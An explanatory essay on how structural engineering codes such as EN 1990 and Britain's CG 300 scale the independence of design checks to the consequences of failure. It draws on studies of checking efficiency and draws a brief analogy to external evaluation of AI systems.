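# Matching the independence of checks to the consequences of AI decisions: what structural engineering offers

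## What is an independent check, and why are safety factors not enough?

Structural engineering codes are the rules engineers follow when they design buildings, bridges and other structures. They mostly cover loads, materials and calculation, but they also cover who should check a design before anyone builds it. Under the European guidance, the worse a failure could be, the more independent the checker should be of the designer. The designer of a greenhouse may check the work alone, an office building's design needs a check by a second person, and the design of a concert hall or grandstand needs a check by a separate organization. The rule comes from EN 1990, the head document of the Eurocodes (Europe's common design standards). Standards Malaysia's *Eurocode* (2010) reproduces EN 1990 in full.

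Engineers already make structures stronger than the expected loads require, but this margin covers only ordinary variation in loads and materials. Most recorded failures have other causes, which is why a code also needs a rule requiring independent checks.

### How safety factors work

Engineers cannot know exactly how strong a beam will be or how heavily its users will load it. Steel strength varies between batches, snow loads vary between winters, and the equations of structural analysis are approximations. Design codes allow for this uncertainty through partial safety factors. The designer multiplies each load by one factor and divides the strength of the material by another, and the design passes if the reduced strength exceeds the effect of the increased loads. The usual Eurocode factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such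 as people, wind and snow. A floor beam that carries 10 kilonewtons per meter of permanent load and another 10 of furniture and people must therefore resist 28.5 kilonewtons per meter, rather than the unfactored total of 20.

Safety factors are based on a decision about how rarely a structure should fail. According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, code writers commonly make a rough assessment of the consequences of each kind of failure, choose a minimum level of reliability to match, and translate it into partial factors.

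Engineers express the level as a reliability index, written β. Let R be the resistance of a structural member and E the effect of the loads on it, both of them uncertain. The margin between them is g = R − E, and the member fails when g is zero or less. If g follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

β = μ / σ and Pf = Φ(−β)

where Pf is the probability of failure and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In words, β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and collapse. For margins with some other distribution, engineers work out Pf first and read β back from it, which is the general definition in JCSS's *Reliability* (JCSS is the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists).

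In a worked example from Thoft-Christensen's *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (2007), a steel member has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimeter, with a standard deviation of 25. The loads produce an average stress of 230, with a standard deviation of 43. The margin between strength and stress averages 150, with a standard deviation of about 50, which gives a β of 3.02 and a probability of failure of 1.3 in 1,000.

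EN 1990 contains minimum values of β for three classes of structure. Over a reference period of 50 years they are:

| Typical structure | Minimum β | Implied probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, farm storage building | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 |
| Office or residential building | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| Grandstand, concert hall | 4.3 | about 9 in 1,000,000 |

Each half-point increase in β cuts the probability of failure roughly seven- or eightfold, because the tail of a bell curve thins out fast.

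Real designs meet these targets only approximately. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, quotes a background report which found that designs with the factors 1.35 and 1.50 meet the middle target of 3.8 on average. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages across a large portfolio of design situations that generally exceed the target, but the results vary widely and a non-negligible percentage of cases fall below it. The index is a tool for comparing designs and tuning codes. A note in EN 1990 calls the probabilities "only notional values", which need not match actual failure rates.

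### What the factors leave out

The main reason for the mismatch is that the probabilities in the table apply to a structure that competent people designed correctly. JCSS's *Target Reliability* has similar targets, which are conditional on quality assurance meant to keep gross errors out. Its figures apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error or ignorance. The new edition of EN 1990 makes similar assumptions. According to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a page from the Italian standards body, they include qualified and experienced designers, reasonable skill and care, and adequate control and supervision. A note to the clause on reliability, which Formichi reproduces, reads, "This document does not make allowance for gross human errors."

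A gross error is a human mistake or omission outside the ordinary uncertainty that safety factors cover. Thoft-Christensen's examples include a designer reading kilograms as newtons or overlooking groundwater pressure, a detailer specifying 20 mm reinforcing bars where the structure needs 40 mm, and a builder pouring a 100 mm slab instead of a 150 mm one. Some gross errors make a structure stronger than necessary. A weak batch of steel falls in the tail of the distribution the designer assumed, whereas a harmful gross error means the designer assumed the wrong distribution.

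The steel member shows what that does. Suppose someone supplies a lower grade by mistake, with an average strength of 280 in place of 380. The average margin drops from 150 to 50, β falls from 3.02 to 1.00, and the probability of failure rises to 0.16, or about 1 in 6. Thoft-Christensen warns against reading much into the particular numbers, but they can be taken a little further to show the scale of the problem. If a fraction p of structures contains the error, the overall probability of failure is

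(1 − p) × 0.0013 + p × 0.16

If one structure in a hundred has the wrong steel, the overall probability of failure is 0.0029, more than double the figure in the designer's calculation. Such errors account for more of the risk when the target is stricter. For office buildings with a target of 7 in 100,000, a mistake this severe in only one building in a thousand would add 16 in 100,000.

If engineers raised the safety factors enough to increase both average strengths in the same example by 10 percent, the probability of failure with the right steel would fall about sixteenfold, to 8 in 100,000. With the wrong steel, it would fall less than threefold, and about 1 member in 17 would still fail. Extra strength therefore absorbs some mistakes, but it protects poorly against large ones and does not make mistakes less frequent. Thoft-Christensen reaches a similar view from past failures, most of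 which minor increases in the factors would not have prevented, and from a cost model with illustrative inputs. In the model, the most economical strength barely changes as long as quality assurance keeps gross errors below 2 percent. At 5 percent, allowing for errors when setting the strength changes the expected total cost by at most 15 percent. He concludes that relatively more money should go to control, inspection and checking.

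*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. The works it cites for this figure date from 1987 to 2001. It also criticizes investigators in the construction industry for mostly stopping once they have found a "human error", without asking what in the project led to it, which makes the category broad enough to include many failures. Failures are also rare. Ren's 2024 doctoral dissertation, also titled *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, cites an estimated annual probability of building collapse below 1 in 100,000. The high share of human error among so few failures is partly a sign that safety factors work well. Even at 60 percent, though, most failures have causes that β does not measure.

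Codes address this gap mainly through checking. EN 1990 has guidance on supervising design and inspecting construction. According to a note in the Standards Malaysia text, the purpose is to eliminate failures due to gross errors and ensure that the structure has the resistance the designer assumed. For the highest class of structure, a designer may multiply the load factors by 1.1, but other measures, such as closer supervision, are normally preferred.

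Checking is not the only defense against error. EN 1990 also requires robustness, meaning that a human error, explosion or impact should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Checking also has limits, because a checker can hope to find only mistakes that somebody at the time could have recognized. Before engineers knew about metal fatigue, a second engineer would have approved a design that was vulnerable to it. Thoft-Christensen regards preventing failures that stem from the whole profession's ignorance as plainly impossible.

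### In what respects can a checker be independent?

In the loosest sense, an independent check is a check by someone who did not do the work. This definition leaves open how separate the two parties are, and they can be separate in several ways, each to a different degree. Suppose a firm designs the roof of a stadium.

If the engineer at the next desk goes through the calculations, the check is independent in the sense that a different person does it. This helps because familiarity makes designers overlook slips in their own work, as Ren and colleagues point out. But that engineer may have helped choose the concept of the roof, and answers to the same project manager with the same deadline. A separate team inside the firm doesn't have those ties, but it still shares the firm's habits and its interest in finishing the job. A review by a different organization, called a third-party check, avoids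 these as well.

A checker's independence also depends on who appoints and pays it. If the design firm does both, an outside checker has a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose work it reviews. If the client or a public authority makes the appointment instead, the checker's incentives change, even though its skill and its position outside the design firm stay the same.

Independence of method and information is easier to overlook, because it does not show up in a contract or a job title. If the design team's software has a bug, an outside firm that feeds the same model into the same software will get the same wrong answer. A hand calculation or a different program could reveal the bug. A checker who receives only the designer's summary of the ground survey cannot notice a soft layer that the summary leaves out. The checker needs the original borehole records, and preferably the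 freedom to ask for more.

Checks are often independent in some of these respects but not others, so calling a check "independent" means little without specifying which. For its strictest level of supervision, EN 1990 calls for a checking organization different from the one that prepared the design. The table doesn't specify who appoints or pays that organization, which method it uses or what documents it receives. A third-party check can therefore meet the requirement even if the checker uses the designer's software and data and is paid by the same party. A colleague of the designer who recalculates the roof by hand from the raw survey is more independent in method and information.

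Independence in any respect does not make a checker competent. Separately from its levels of supervision, the guidance in EN 1990 allows national authorities to classify designers and checkers by their competence and experience with the type of structure. A study of 120 building failures, cited by Thoft-Christensen, suggests why they might want to. Lack of experience among the people involved accounted for over 60 percent of the failures, and a poor grasp of the relevant design concepts was the major cause in about half. An outside checker with the same lack of experience would have been of little use in those cases.

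Thoroughness is another separate quality of a check. Ren and colleagues describe research that distinguishes a detailed check, in which an independent engineer examines the design closely, from an overview check. The same person could do either and would presumably find different things in each. An experienced outside firm with two days and a set of drawings may well find less than a colleague with two weeks and the full calculations. Engineers call the share of existing errors that a check finds its checking efficiency. It depends on who the checker is, what the checker knows, and how much time and material the checker gets.

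### Terms for checking AI systems

Three terms describe the corresponding activities in artificial intelligence (AI). An AI evaluation is the testing or examination of an AI system to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. A deployment review is the decision whether the system may be put to a given use, and under what conditions. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that evaluates the system or examines the developer's claims about its safety. The stakes of a deployment review vary as widely as those of a building design. A shop that lets an AI system draft product descriptions, which staff read before publishing, risks a few embarrassing sentences. A grid operator that lets an AI system switch power lines without human approval risks a regional blackout. In either case, an external evaluator is independent in organization but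 may not be independent in payment, method or information, because the developer may choose the evaluator, pay for the work, supply the tests and decide which records to hand over.

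## How do structural codes decide who checks a design?

The guidance in Annex B of the structural code EN 1990 grades each structure by the harm its failure would do to people, the economy and the environment. This grade, called the consequence class, determines who should check the design, who should inspect the construction and, optionally, how much extra strength to add.

Britain's highway authorities use a more detailed system, CG 300, which also takes account of how difficult a design is. For most structures, a public authority must agree to the design's premises before the detailed work begins. CG 300 also limits what designers and checkers may show each other.

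### The three classes in EN 1990

| Consequence class | Typical structure | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction | Load multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1: low risk to life, little other damage | Greenhouse, farm storage building | The person who prepared it | The people doing the work | 0.9 |
| CC2: medium risk to life, considerable other damage | Office or residential building | Different people from those who prepared it, under their organization's procedures | Inspectors working under the organization's procedures | 1.0 |
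| CC3: high risk to life, or very great other damage | Grandstand, concert hall | A different organization | A third party | 1.1 |

Annex B connects these columns through further labels. Each consequence class has a matching reliability class (RC1 to RC3), which carries the target for β. Each reliability class has a matching design supervision level (DSL1 to DSL3) and inspection level (IL1 to IL3). The numbers usually agree, so a CC3 grandstand has RC3, DSL3 and IL3. But national rules or the client's brief can set a different supervision level, for example when the owner of an ordinary office block asks for an outside check.

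The class depends on what would happen if the structure failed, not on how hard it was to design. A barn that stores hay belongs in class 1. If the owner turns it into a wedding venue without changing the frame, it moves up at least one class and a self-check is no longer enough. Individual parts can also have their own class, so a column that holds up an entire roof may belong in a higher class than the small beams between the rafters.

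Suppose the designers of a farm shed, an office block and a grandstand all forget to include the weight of the roof covering in their calculations. Only the designer checks the shed's calculations, and someone who forgot the covering once can easily forget it again. A colleague of the designer checks those for the office block, and an outside organization checks those for the grandstand.

Site inspection covers gross errors made during construction. An organization that approves the drawings of a grandstand cannot tell from them whether the builder will later pour a slab too thin. Annex B therefore pairs the outside check of the design with an outside inspection of the construction.

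The load multiplier, written K<sub>FI</sub>, changes the partial factors on loads that work against the structure. The floor beam in the earlier example, which must resist 28.5 kilonewtons per meter in an ordinary office, would need to resist

0.9 × 28.5 = 25.65 kilonewtons per meter in class 1

1.1 × 28.5 = 31.35 kilonewtons per meter in class 3

A designer could apply the higher figure to a grandstand without showing anyone the calculations. The higher figure would help against a weak batch of steel or an unusually heavy crowd, but it would do little about a large design mistake. This is a good reason for Annex B's preference for closer supervision in the highest class.

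EN 1990 itself does not make any of this compulsory. Annex B is "informative", which in European standards means that it binds nobody until national rules or a contract adopt it, and national rules differ. Denmark's building regulations, for example, classify structures by complexity as well as by the consequences of failure, and require a certified structural engineer for all but the lowest class. Identical grandstands in different countries may therefore get different checks, even if both designers follow the Eurocodes.

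The second generation of EN 1990 extends the scale to five classes, CC0 to CC4. The Eurocodes' ordinary design rules cover CC1 to CC3. Structures in CC4, where failure would be even worse than at a grandstand, may need additional rules, and those in CC0 may use simpler ones. The new edition also has separate levels for design quality, design checking, execution (the construction work) and inspection, so a country can set stricter requirements for the design work or for its checking without changing the rest.

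### The bridge failures behind the British system

Annex B leaves some questions open, including when the check should start, which parts of the designer's work the checker may see and who settles a disagreement. British highway engineers have had rules on these points for about fifty years. The current rules are in CG 300, National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025). National Highways runs England's motorways and main roads, and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use the same document with national annexes.

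Version 0.2.1, dated February 2025, was in force when National Highways' *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges index* (2025) appeared that April. By April 2026 National Highways had marked that version as superseded, so a project team would need its successor for current clause numbers and size limits. The basic scheme has long been stable. The Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), an earlier version from National Highways' predecessor, has the same four categories and the same approval in principle.

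The system grew out of a series of disasters around 1970, when bridges over the Yarra in Melbourne, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria failed during construction. The Melbourne collapse alone killed 35 workers. In response, the British government set up an inquiry under Alec Merrison into the design and erection of steel box girder bridges, whose decks rest on long hollow boxes of steel plate.

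According to National Highways, the Ministry of Transport changed its procedures after the failures and the Merrison report. The ministry would still examine a design's criteria and methods, but instead of examining the computations, it would require a certificate that someone had independently checked the design and the figures. It also introduced approval in principle for all but minor structures, to settle the type of bridge, its materials and the methods of analysis before detailed design began.

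This divided the work between two kinds of reviewer. Under the new arrangement, the authority concentrates on the premises, such as the choice of bridge and the method, because checking thousands of lines of arithmetic would leave a ministry engineer little time to ask whether the method suits the bridge. The checker concentrates on how the designer applies those premises. The checker may question them too, but someone who gets a finished design and a deadline is in a poor position to object to the choice of bridge.

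The failures had happened during erection, when a half-built bridge carries loads in ways the finished one does not. A separate standard, BE 1/74, covered independent checks of erection proposals and temporary works for major highway structures. The Highways Agency merged it into the general procedure in 2002.

The same 2002 edition distinguishes technical approval from quality assurance. Quality assurance records that an organization followed good management practice, and the Highways Agency allows it as a supplement to the technical requirements but "in no way" as a substitute for them. A firm can fully document a procedure that never tests whether the bridge will stand up. The case for technical approval rests on judgment rather than measurement. National Highways expects that the discipline of the process "should reduce the possibility of errors".

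### Setting the category

CG 300 covers new structures as well as the assessment, repair and demolition of existing ones. It includes structures as small as lighting columns, retaining walls above 1.5 meters and culverts wider than 0.9 meters. Every proposal goes into one of four categories. The designer proposes the category, and the technical approval authority (the body that reviews the proposal on behalf of the road's owner) agrees to it or asks for a different one.

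| Category | Examples | Approval in principle | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m; retaining wall under 2.5 m | Not required | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single span from 5 m to under 20 m, with limited skew; retaining wall from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Required unless the authority agrees that it adds no value | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
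| 2 | Everything that fits no other category | Required unless the authority agrees that it adds no value | A separate team, which may belong to the same organization |
| 3 | Any span over 50 m; movable bridges; suspension systems; novel designs; retaining walls of 14 m or more | Required | A team from a separate organization |

Even the lowest category in CG 300 requires a second engineer, so it has no equivalent of the tier at which EN 1990 would accept a self-check. Its scope helps to explain why. Technical approval does not apply where public safety is not at issue, such as for temporary works in an open field. A short bridge on a public road may be simple, but public safety is at issue because people will drive over it at speed.

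The categories also differ from the Eurocode classes in that most of their specific criteria concern difficulty, such as long spans, high skew (the angle by which a bridge departs from a square crossing), difficult foundations, and critical parts that inspectors cannot easily reach. National Highways does list the potential consequences of failure among the grounds for choosing a category, together with the complexity of the design and the cost over the structure's life. But a simple 15-meter bridge that carries a busy motorway over a stream can go into category 1, while a 60-meter bridge that carries a farm track over the same motorway goes into category 3 because of its span.

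Grading by difficulty makes sense if the aim is to limit expected harm. In simplified form,

expected harm from design errors = probability that a serious error survives × harm if it does

A consequence class reflects only the harm a failure would cause. Length, novelty and awkward foundations are rough signs that failure is more likely, because there are more chances to make mistakes and fewer engineers have enough experience to notice them. The weakness of relying on these signs is that a simple structure can get a modest check even if its failure would be very harmful. CG 300 leaves that problem to judgment. Its category boundaries "are not rigid", and the authority may ask for a higher or lower category than the criteria suggest.

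Novelty can also move a structure to a higher category after the designer has chosen one. A departure is any feature that deviates from the applicable standards or falls outside them. Designers use departures to introduce new techniques and research findings, and must justify each one by its benefits and drawbacks. Categories 0 and 1 are only for structures with no departures. If one comes up later, the authority reviews the category, and National Highways expects the structure will typically move to category 2. The structure may keep its original category if the departure has little or no effect on it. Under the Highways Agency's slightly stricter 2002 rule, the structure moved automatically unless the authority made that exception.

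A 4-meter culvert with an unfamiliar type of reinforcement could thus need a check by a separate team rather than by a teammate. Its size and traffic would be the same, but the standards would no longer cover its design.

### Approval in principle

To see how the later steps work, suppose a firm is designing a larger bridge, a concrete road bridge with a 60-meter main span over a motorway, on soft ground. The concrete is post-tensioned, meaning that crews tighten steel cables inside it after it hardens. The long span, the post-tensioning and the difficult foundations are each enough to put the bridge in category 3.

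If there are several realistic and affordable ways to make the crossing, the firm first submits an options report that compares them. It then prepares the approval in principle, which National Highways defines as the record of the agreed basis and criteria for the detailed design. The model form asks for:

- the type of structure, its foundations and its intended working life
- the loads, including exceptionally heavy vehicles and actions during construction
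- the methods of analysis, with a diagram of the simplified structure that the engineers will analyze
- the assumptions about stiffness and the range of soil properties
- the applicable standards and any departures from them
- the proposed category and, for category 3, the name of the checker.

A note to the form states that "software", "spreadsheets" and "hand calculations" are not acceptable answers to the question about methods of analysis. The authority wants to know which theory the engineers will apply, and a program's name does not identify it. The form also asks for the Eurocode consequence class, reliability class, inspection level and design supervision level, so the two grading systems appear on the same few pages.

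Calculations and detailed drawings are not part of the submission, and the authority will not review them if the firm sends them. Its engineers review the criteria, the methods, the ground conditions and the adequacy of existing records, and they can ask for more investigation. If the ground survey is not finished, the firm has to say when it expects the results and what it used instead to choose the foundations. The survey then goes into a separately signed addendum.

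For category 3, the authority also accepts or rejects the checker the designer proposes, based on the checker's relevant experience and competence. Germany and Singapore have their own rules on who appoints a checker.

The leaders of the design team and the check team both sign the form before it goes to the authority. The checker therefore knows the premises early and can object while a change is still cheap. But by the time the detailed check begins, the checker has already endorsed the loads and methods that the designer will use, so it does not approach them with a fresh view.

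Once the authority has signed, the design must comply with the document. A change to the agreed basis makes the approval invalid until the authority accepts a revision. The approval expires after three years if construction has not begun, and the designer must then review it and submit it again. The designer and the checker remain responsible for their own work, and the authority's signature does not transfer that responsibility to the road's owner.

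Authorities check some factory-made structures and products less closely. If a product carries a recognized conformity mark and the project uses it as intended, the authority confirms only that its declared performance meets the project's needs. The authority still reviews the installation, but relies on the separate rules behind the mark to cover manufacture.

### Two sets of calculations

The check covers every aspect of the design, including whether the drawings and specifications correctly reflect the results of the calculations. For the 60-meter bridge, an outside team does this work, possibly while the designers do theirs.

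Clause 2.74, the most distinctive rule, requires the checker's models and analysis to be independent of the designer's and bars the two sides from exchanging calculation sheets or similar analytical work. They may talk during the job to ensure their results are comparable. The clause makes no exception for the lower categories. In this respect, CG 300 is stricter for a small bridge than Annex B of EN 1990 is for a grandstand, where an outside checker could just read through the designer's calculations.

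Some simple figures show the purpose of the ban. For a beam of length L that rests on supports at both ends and carries an even load of w per meter, the largest bending moment is

M = wL² / 8

Suppose the full load on the bridge is 200 kilonewtons per meter, but the designer leaves out the 20 that come from the road surface and barriers. Treating the 60-meter main span as a simple beam, the designer calculates a bending moment of 180 × 60² / 8 = 81,000 kilonewton-meters. The checker, who adds up the loads separately, gets 200 × 60² / 8 = 90,000. When they compare results, they see the difference of 9,000 and look for a mistake. If the checker had started from the designer's sheets, they might have checked the arithmetic, found no fault and never noticed the missing load.

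The rule has limits, because the two teams may use the same method of analysis and the same program, though each must answer for the accuracy of its own software. Both also work from the same approval in principle. If that document contained the wrong load, the two results could agree at 81,000. The checker must report anything in the document that it thinks needs to change, but it can only do so if it notices the problem.

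If the designer and the checker cannot resolve a disagreement, it goes to the authority. Under CG 300 the checker must notify the authority immediately, and must send both the authority and the designer its report on any changes it considers necessary. Without a third party to turn to, a checker who finds a fault could only try to persuade a designer who may have a deadline and a fee at stake.

### Certificates before construction and opening

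The process ends with signed certificates, and the project is delayed if any signature is missing. A team leader and a senior representative of each organization certify that they completed the work with due professional skill and care. Each signatory must be competent in the field and list their qualifications. One organization takes responsibility for the whole design and one for the whole check, even if specialists handled the foundations or the deck. This reduces the risk that two correct parts fail to fit together because nobody looked at the connection between them.

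Construction cannot start until the authority has formally accepted the design and check certificates. The contractor and a works examiner sign a further certificate, which covers compliance during construction. The works examiner is an organization named in the contract to examine the work independently, and it also tells the authority about any change on site that affects the structure. Such a change requires an addendum to the approval in principle and revised certificates.

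The public may not use the bridge until the authority has accepted the construction certificate. The authority can agree to an interim version so that the road can open while the contractor finishes the final drawings and schedules. The authority can therefore withhold its consent for the 60-meter bridge before detailed design, before construction and before opening.

### Checks on temporary works

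Temporary works are the scaffolds, props and other arrangements that support a structure or provide access to it while people build or alter it. They may stand for only a few weeks, but they can carry the full weight of an unfinished bridge. CG 300 sorts them first by who could suffer injury or damage.

Type N works cannot affect anyone outside the main contractor's control or anyone else's property, and the contractor decides how to check them. Type S works need an independent check of their effect on the permanent structure but pose no risk to the public. The authority asks for a certificate of that check but not for an approval in principle or a design certificate. Type P works could affect a road or another place open to the public. They normally fall into category 2 or 3 and go through the full procedure. If the builders of the 60-meter bridge put up temporary towers beside live traffic,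 the towers are type P, however simple their design. Public exposure determines the grade of temporary works much more directly than it does for permanent bridges.

Elsewhere in British construction, contractors grade temporary works with BS 5975, a British Standard that has four categories of design check:

| Category | Type of design | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard solutions | Another member of the site or design team |
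| 1 | Simple designs | Another member of the design team |
| 2 | More complex designs | Someone who took no part in the design and whom the designer did not consult |
| 3 | Complex or innovative designs | Another organization |

Under BS 5975, a colleague who helped the designer choose the scheme cannot do a category 2 check, even if the help was informal and they never worked on the calculations. Under EN 1990, the same colleague counts as a different person from the designer and could check the design of an office block.

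National Highways also has a procedure for when an outside party, such as a developer, proposes unusual temporary works beyond the authority's expertise. The authority gives no opinion on whether the works are acceptable. Instead, the developer signs a legal agreement, carries public liability insurance and certifies that a competent organization independent of the developer has checked the proposal. The authority must agree to the checker's experience before the developer hires it, and can still stop the works over an unresolved safety issue. If the method is innovative or has little or no track record, National Highways recommends trying it first on a test site or a minor road.

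## How many errors does each kind of check catch?

Surveys suggest that a second engineer who works through a set of calculations finds 60 to 80 percent of the very large errors but far fewer of the omitted steps. Designers who recheck their own work mostly find small slips. None of the studies measured whether a separate organization finds more errors than a separate team, although CG 300 requires a separate organization to check the most difficult structures.

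### How often engineers make mistakes

In the 1980s Robert Melchers, an engineer in Australia, studied how often people make mistakes in the small steps of a design. According to Ren and colleagues, he surveyed 423 engineering students on three tasks: looking up a value in a table, doing a calculation and ranking numbers. His colleague Mark Stewart later surveyed 25 design tasks of similar difficulty and found an average error rate of 0.0163, or about one mistake in 61 tasks.

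Harder tasks have much higher rates. The Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994), a review for the US body that coordinates research on ship structures, lists these figures from the Australian studies:

| Task | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a table | 1.3% |
| Ranking numbers | 1.4% |
| Interpreting a code | 1.5% |
| Choosing the direction of a load | 10% |
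| Choosing a load coefficient | 13% |
| Combining loads | 42% |
| Applying a factor that reduces a load | 80% |

Someone can look up a number correctly without knowing what it is for, but to combine loads, an engineer has to work out which of them could act on the structure at the same time. An engineer who misunderstands the rule will probably get it wrong every time.

Even the low rates add up over a whole design. If a design takes 100 steps, each with the average error rate of 0.0163, it will contain 1.6 errors on average. If the errors also occur independently of each other, the chance that it contains none is

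(1 − 0.0163)<sup>100</sup> = 0.19

or about one in five. Stewart's data did not quite fit this simple picture. Of the three formulas he tried, the best fit was one in which the error rate itself varies (a beta-binomial distribution). Errors therefore cluster, so more designs than one in five would be free of errors, while others would contain several.

### What the checkers found

Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied three kinds of check. For self-checks, they used engineering students' reassessed examination answers. For detailed checks, they planted several errors in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave the set to practicing engineers. For overview checks, they asked engineers to judge whether finished designs were adequate.

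The self-checks were good at finding minor calculation errors but poor at finding misconceptions and oversights. They also found small errors more often than large ones, which surprised the researchers because engineers commonly assume that large errors are easier to see. The Ship Structure Committee quotes the researchers' suggestion that designers "tend to be more concerned with relatively minor details and technicalities". Designers also seldom doubted their deliberate decisions. A designer who wrongly believes that a wall will shelter the frame from the wind can recheck every multiplication and still have the wrong load, because the designer never reviews that belief.

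Detailed checks by another engineer showed the opposite pattern, with large errors easier to find than small ones. At an error size of 200 percent, the checking efficiency was between 60 and 80 percent, so checkers still missed between one in five and two in five of these errors.

Efficiency rose with checking time along an S-shaped curve, reaching about 80 percent after 30 to 40 minutes on the tasks in the survey. The researchers attribute the shape to how a checker works. The checker spends the first minutes trying to understand the design and finds few errors, then finds most of them while going through the steps one by one. After that, extra time yields less and less. If a manager halves the time for a check, the checker still needs the opening minutes to understand the design, so the number of errors found may fall by more than half.

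In the overview study, 105 practicing engineers judged 11 simple beams, each with a different arrangement of loads. Experienced engineers were no better than others at telling whether a beam was safe. They were better at noticing when a safe beam was larger than necessary, which saves money but does not prevent a collapse. This seems to conflict with the study of 120 building failures, most of which involved inexperience. One possible explanation is that judging a simple beam requires little of what engineers learn from experience. An engineer who has designed ten stadium roofs, for example, knows things about stadium roofs that the survey would not have tested.

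Checks did worst at catching omissions. According to the Ship Structure Committee, checking efficiency was more than ten times lower for steps the designer had left out than for steps done wrongly. At that ratio, a check that finds 80 percent of the wrong numbers would find fewer than 8 percent of the missing ones. The studies mainly concerned wrong numbers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size. The difference does fit the way people read, since a checker can see and question a wrong number, but nothing on the page draws attention to a load the designer forgot. The Australian surveys did not test how much a ban on exchanging calculation sheets, like the one in CG 300, would help with such omissions.

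These numbers come from small surveys about simple structures. *Checking Models in Structural Design* describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary. The self-checking data came from students, who may differ from working designers, since designers have more practice but are also more attached to their own designs. The figures are best read as rough estimates of the effects of time and type of error.

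### One mistake, two ways of working

A more recent experiment shows that the result can depend strongly on how an engineer examines a model. For *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) recruited 54 technical staff with a median of 12 years' work experience from Draper Laboratory, an American engineering company that works mainly on space and defense. Each participant used a computer simulation of a toy catapult to try to land a ball as close as possible to a target 2.44 meters away. They could vary seven things, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and whether the arm was magnesium or aluminum.

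Savoie and Frey had planted a mistake in the simulation by swapping the masses of the two arms. The mistake was substantial, since the choice of arm had the third-largest effect on where the ball landed. The participants did not know about it. The experimenter told them only to treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it and they were running it for the first time.

Half of the participants changed one setting at a time and kept any change that improved the shot. The other half followed a fractional factorial design, a standard statistical plan that changes several settings together to get more precise estimates from the same number of runs. Any two runs in this design differed in four of the seven settings. Both groups made eight runs and, from the second run on, predicted each result before seeing it.

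Afterward, 14 of the 27 engineers who had changed one setting at a time identified the mistake without being told there was one, compared with 1 of the 27 in the other group. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 such experiments.

The likely reason is that people can predict the effect of one change but not of four. An engineer who only replaces a light arm with a heavy one expects the ball to fall shorter, and can tell that something is wrong if it flies farther. If the launch angle, the rubber bands and the ball have changed as well, almost any result looks plausible. Video recordings support this explanation. Independent raters judged that engineers in the one-change group looked surprised in 85 percent of the cases in which the mistake affected their comparison, and in 40 percent of the others. In the other group the figures were 48 and 42 percent, so those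 engineers looked surprised about equally often in both kinds of case.

Knowledge of physics also helped, but less than the method did. Savoie and Frey estimated that an engineer using the harder method would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up for the disadvantage.

The experiment covered one model, one mistake and one company, and the participants were trying to improve a design rather than check it, so 14 out of 27 is not a checking efficiency for structural work. But it shows that people from the same organization, with similar skills and the same simulation, can find a serious mistake about half the time or almost never, a difference that would not appear on an organization chart. For practical work, Savoie and Frey recommend that engineers make at least a few comparisons simple enough to predict, even when the main analysis must be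 complicated.

Practicing engineers also report finding many errors through comparison. For *Quick Methods Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 structural engineers from nine firms about occasions when a result had looked unreasonable. They described 67 specific cases and 20 common problems. Of these 87 examples, 23 were found by comparing two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. Another 22 were found because someone remembered similar projects, and 14 were discovered only during or after construction.

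In 28 of the 67 specific cases, the engineers had found the mistake in their own work. In the other 39, one person had found another's mistake. Hanson takes this as evidence for having a second person check the work, but also points out that experienced engineers spend much of their time reviewing other people's work and may not like to talk about their own mistakes. The interviews cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the engineers and their colleagues missed.

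### How much a second check adds

Since no single check finds everything, a firm has to decide whether to spend more time on one check or add another. Researchers have used simple formulas to compare the options. One early model, which Ren and colleagues attribute to Kupfer and Rackwitz, describes the effect of time with an exponential curve:

c(t) = 1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>

Here c is the checking efficiency, t is the time spent and T is a constant that depends on the task. If a checker finds 80 percent of the errors in 35 minutes, T is about 22 minutes. The same checker would find 37 percent in 10 minutes and 96 percent in 70. The curve climbs fastest at the start, whereas the Australian survey found a slow start, so it probably overstates how many errors short checks catch. It also implies that another 35 minutes of checking would find 80 percent of the remaining errors, which is optimistic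 because the checker has already missed them once.

A second checker starts afresh. If each check finds a share c of the errors that are present when it begins, the share remaining after n checks is

(1 − c)<sup>n</sup>

For efficiencies of 0.6 and 0.9, this gives:

| Number of checks | Errors remaining if c = 0.6 | Errors remaining if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.1% |

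The 100-step design with 1.6 errors would have an average of 0.26 errors left after two checks at the lower efficiency, or about one in every four designs. After two checks at the higher efficiency it would have 0.016, or about one in every 60 designs. Two checks at the lower efficiency leave more errors than one at the higher, so a firm may do better to improve its first check before paying for a second.

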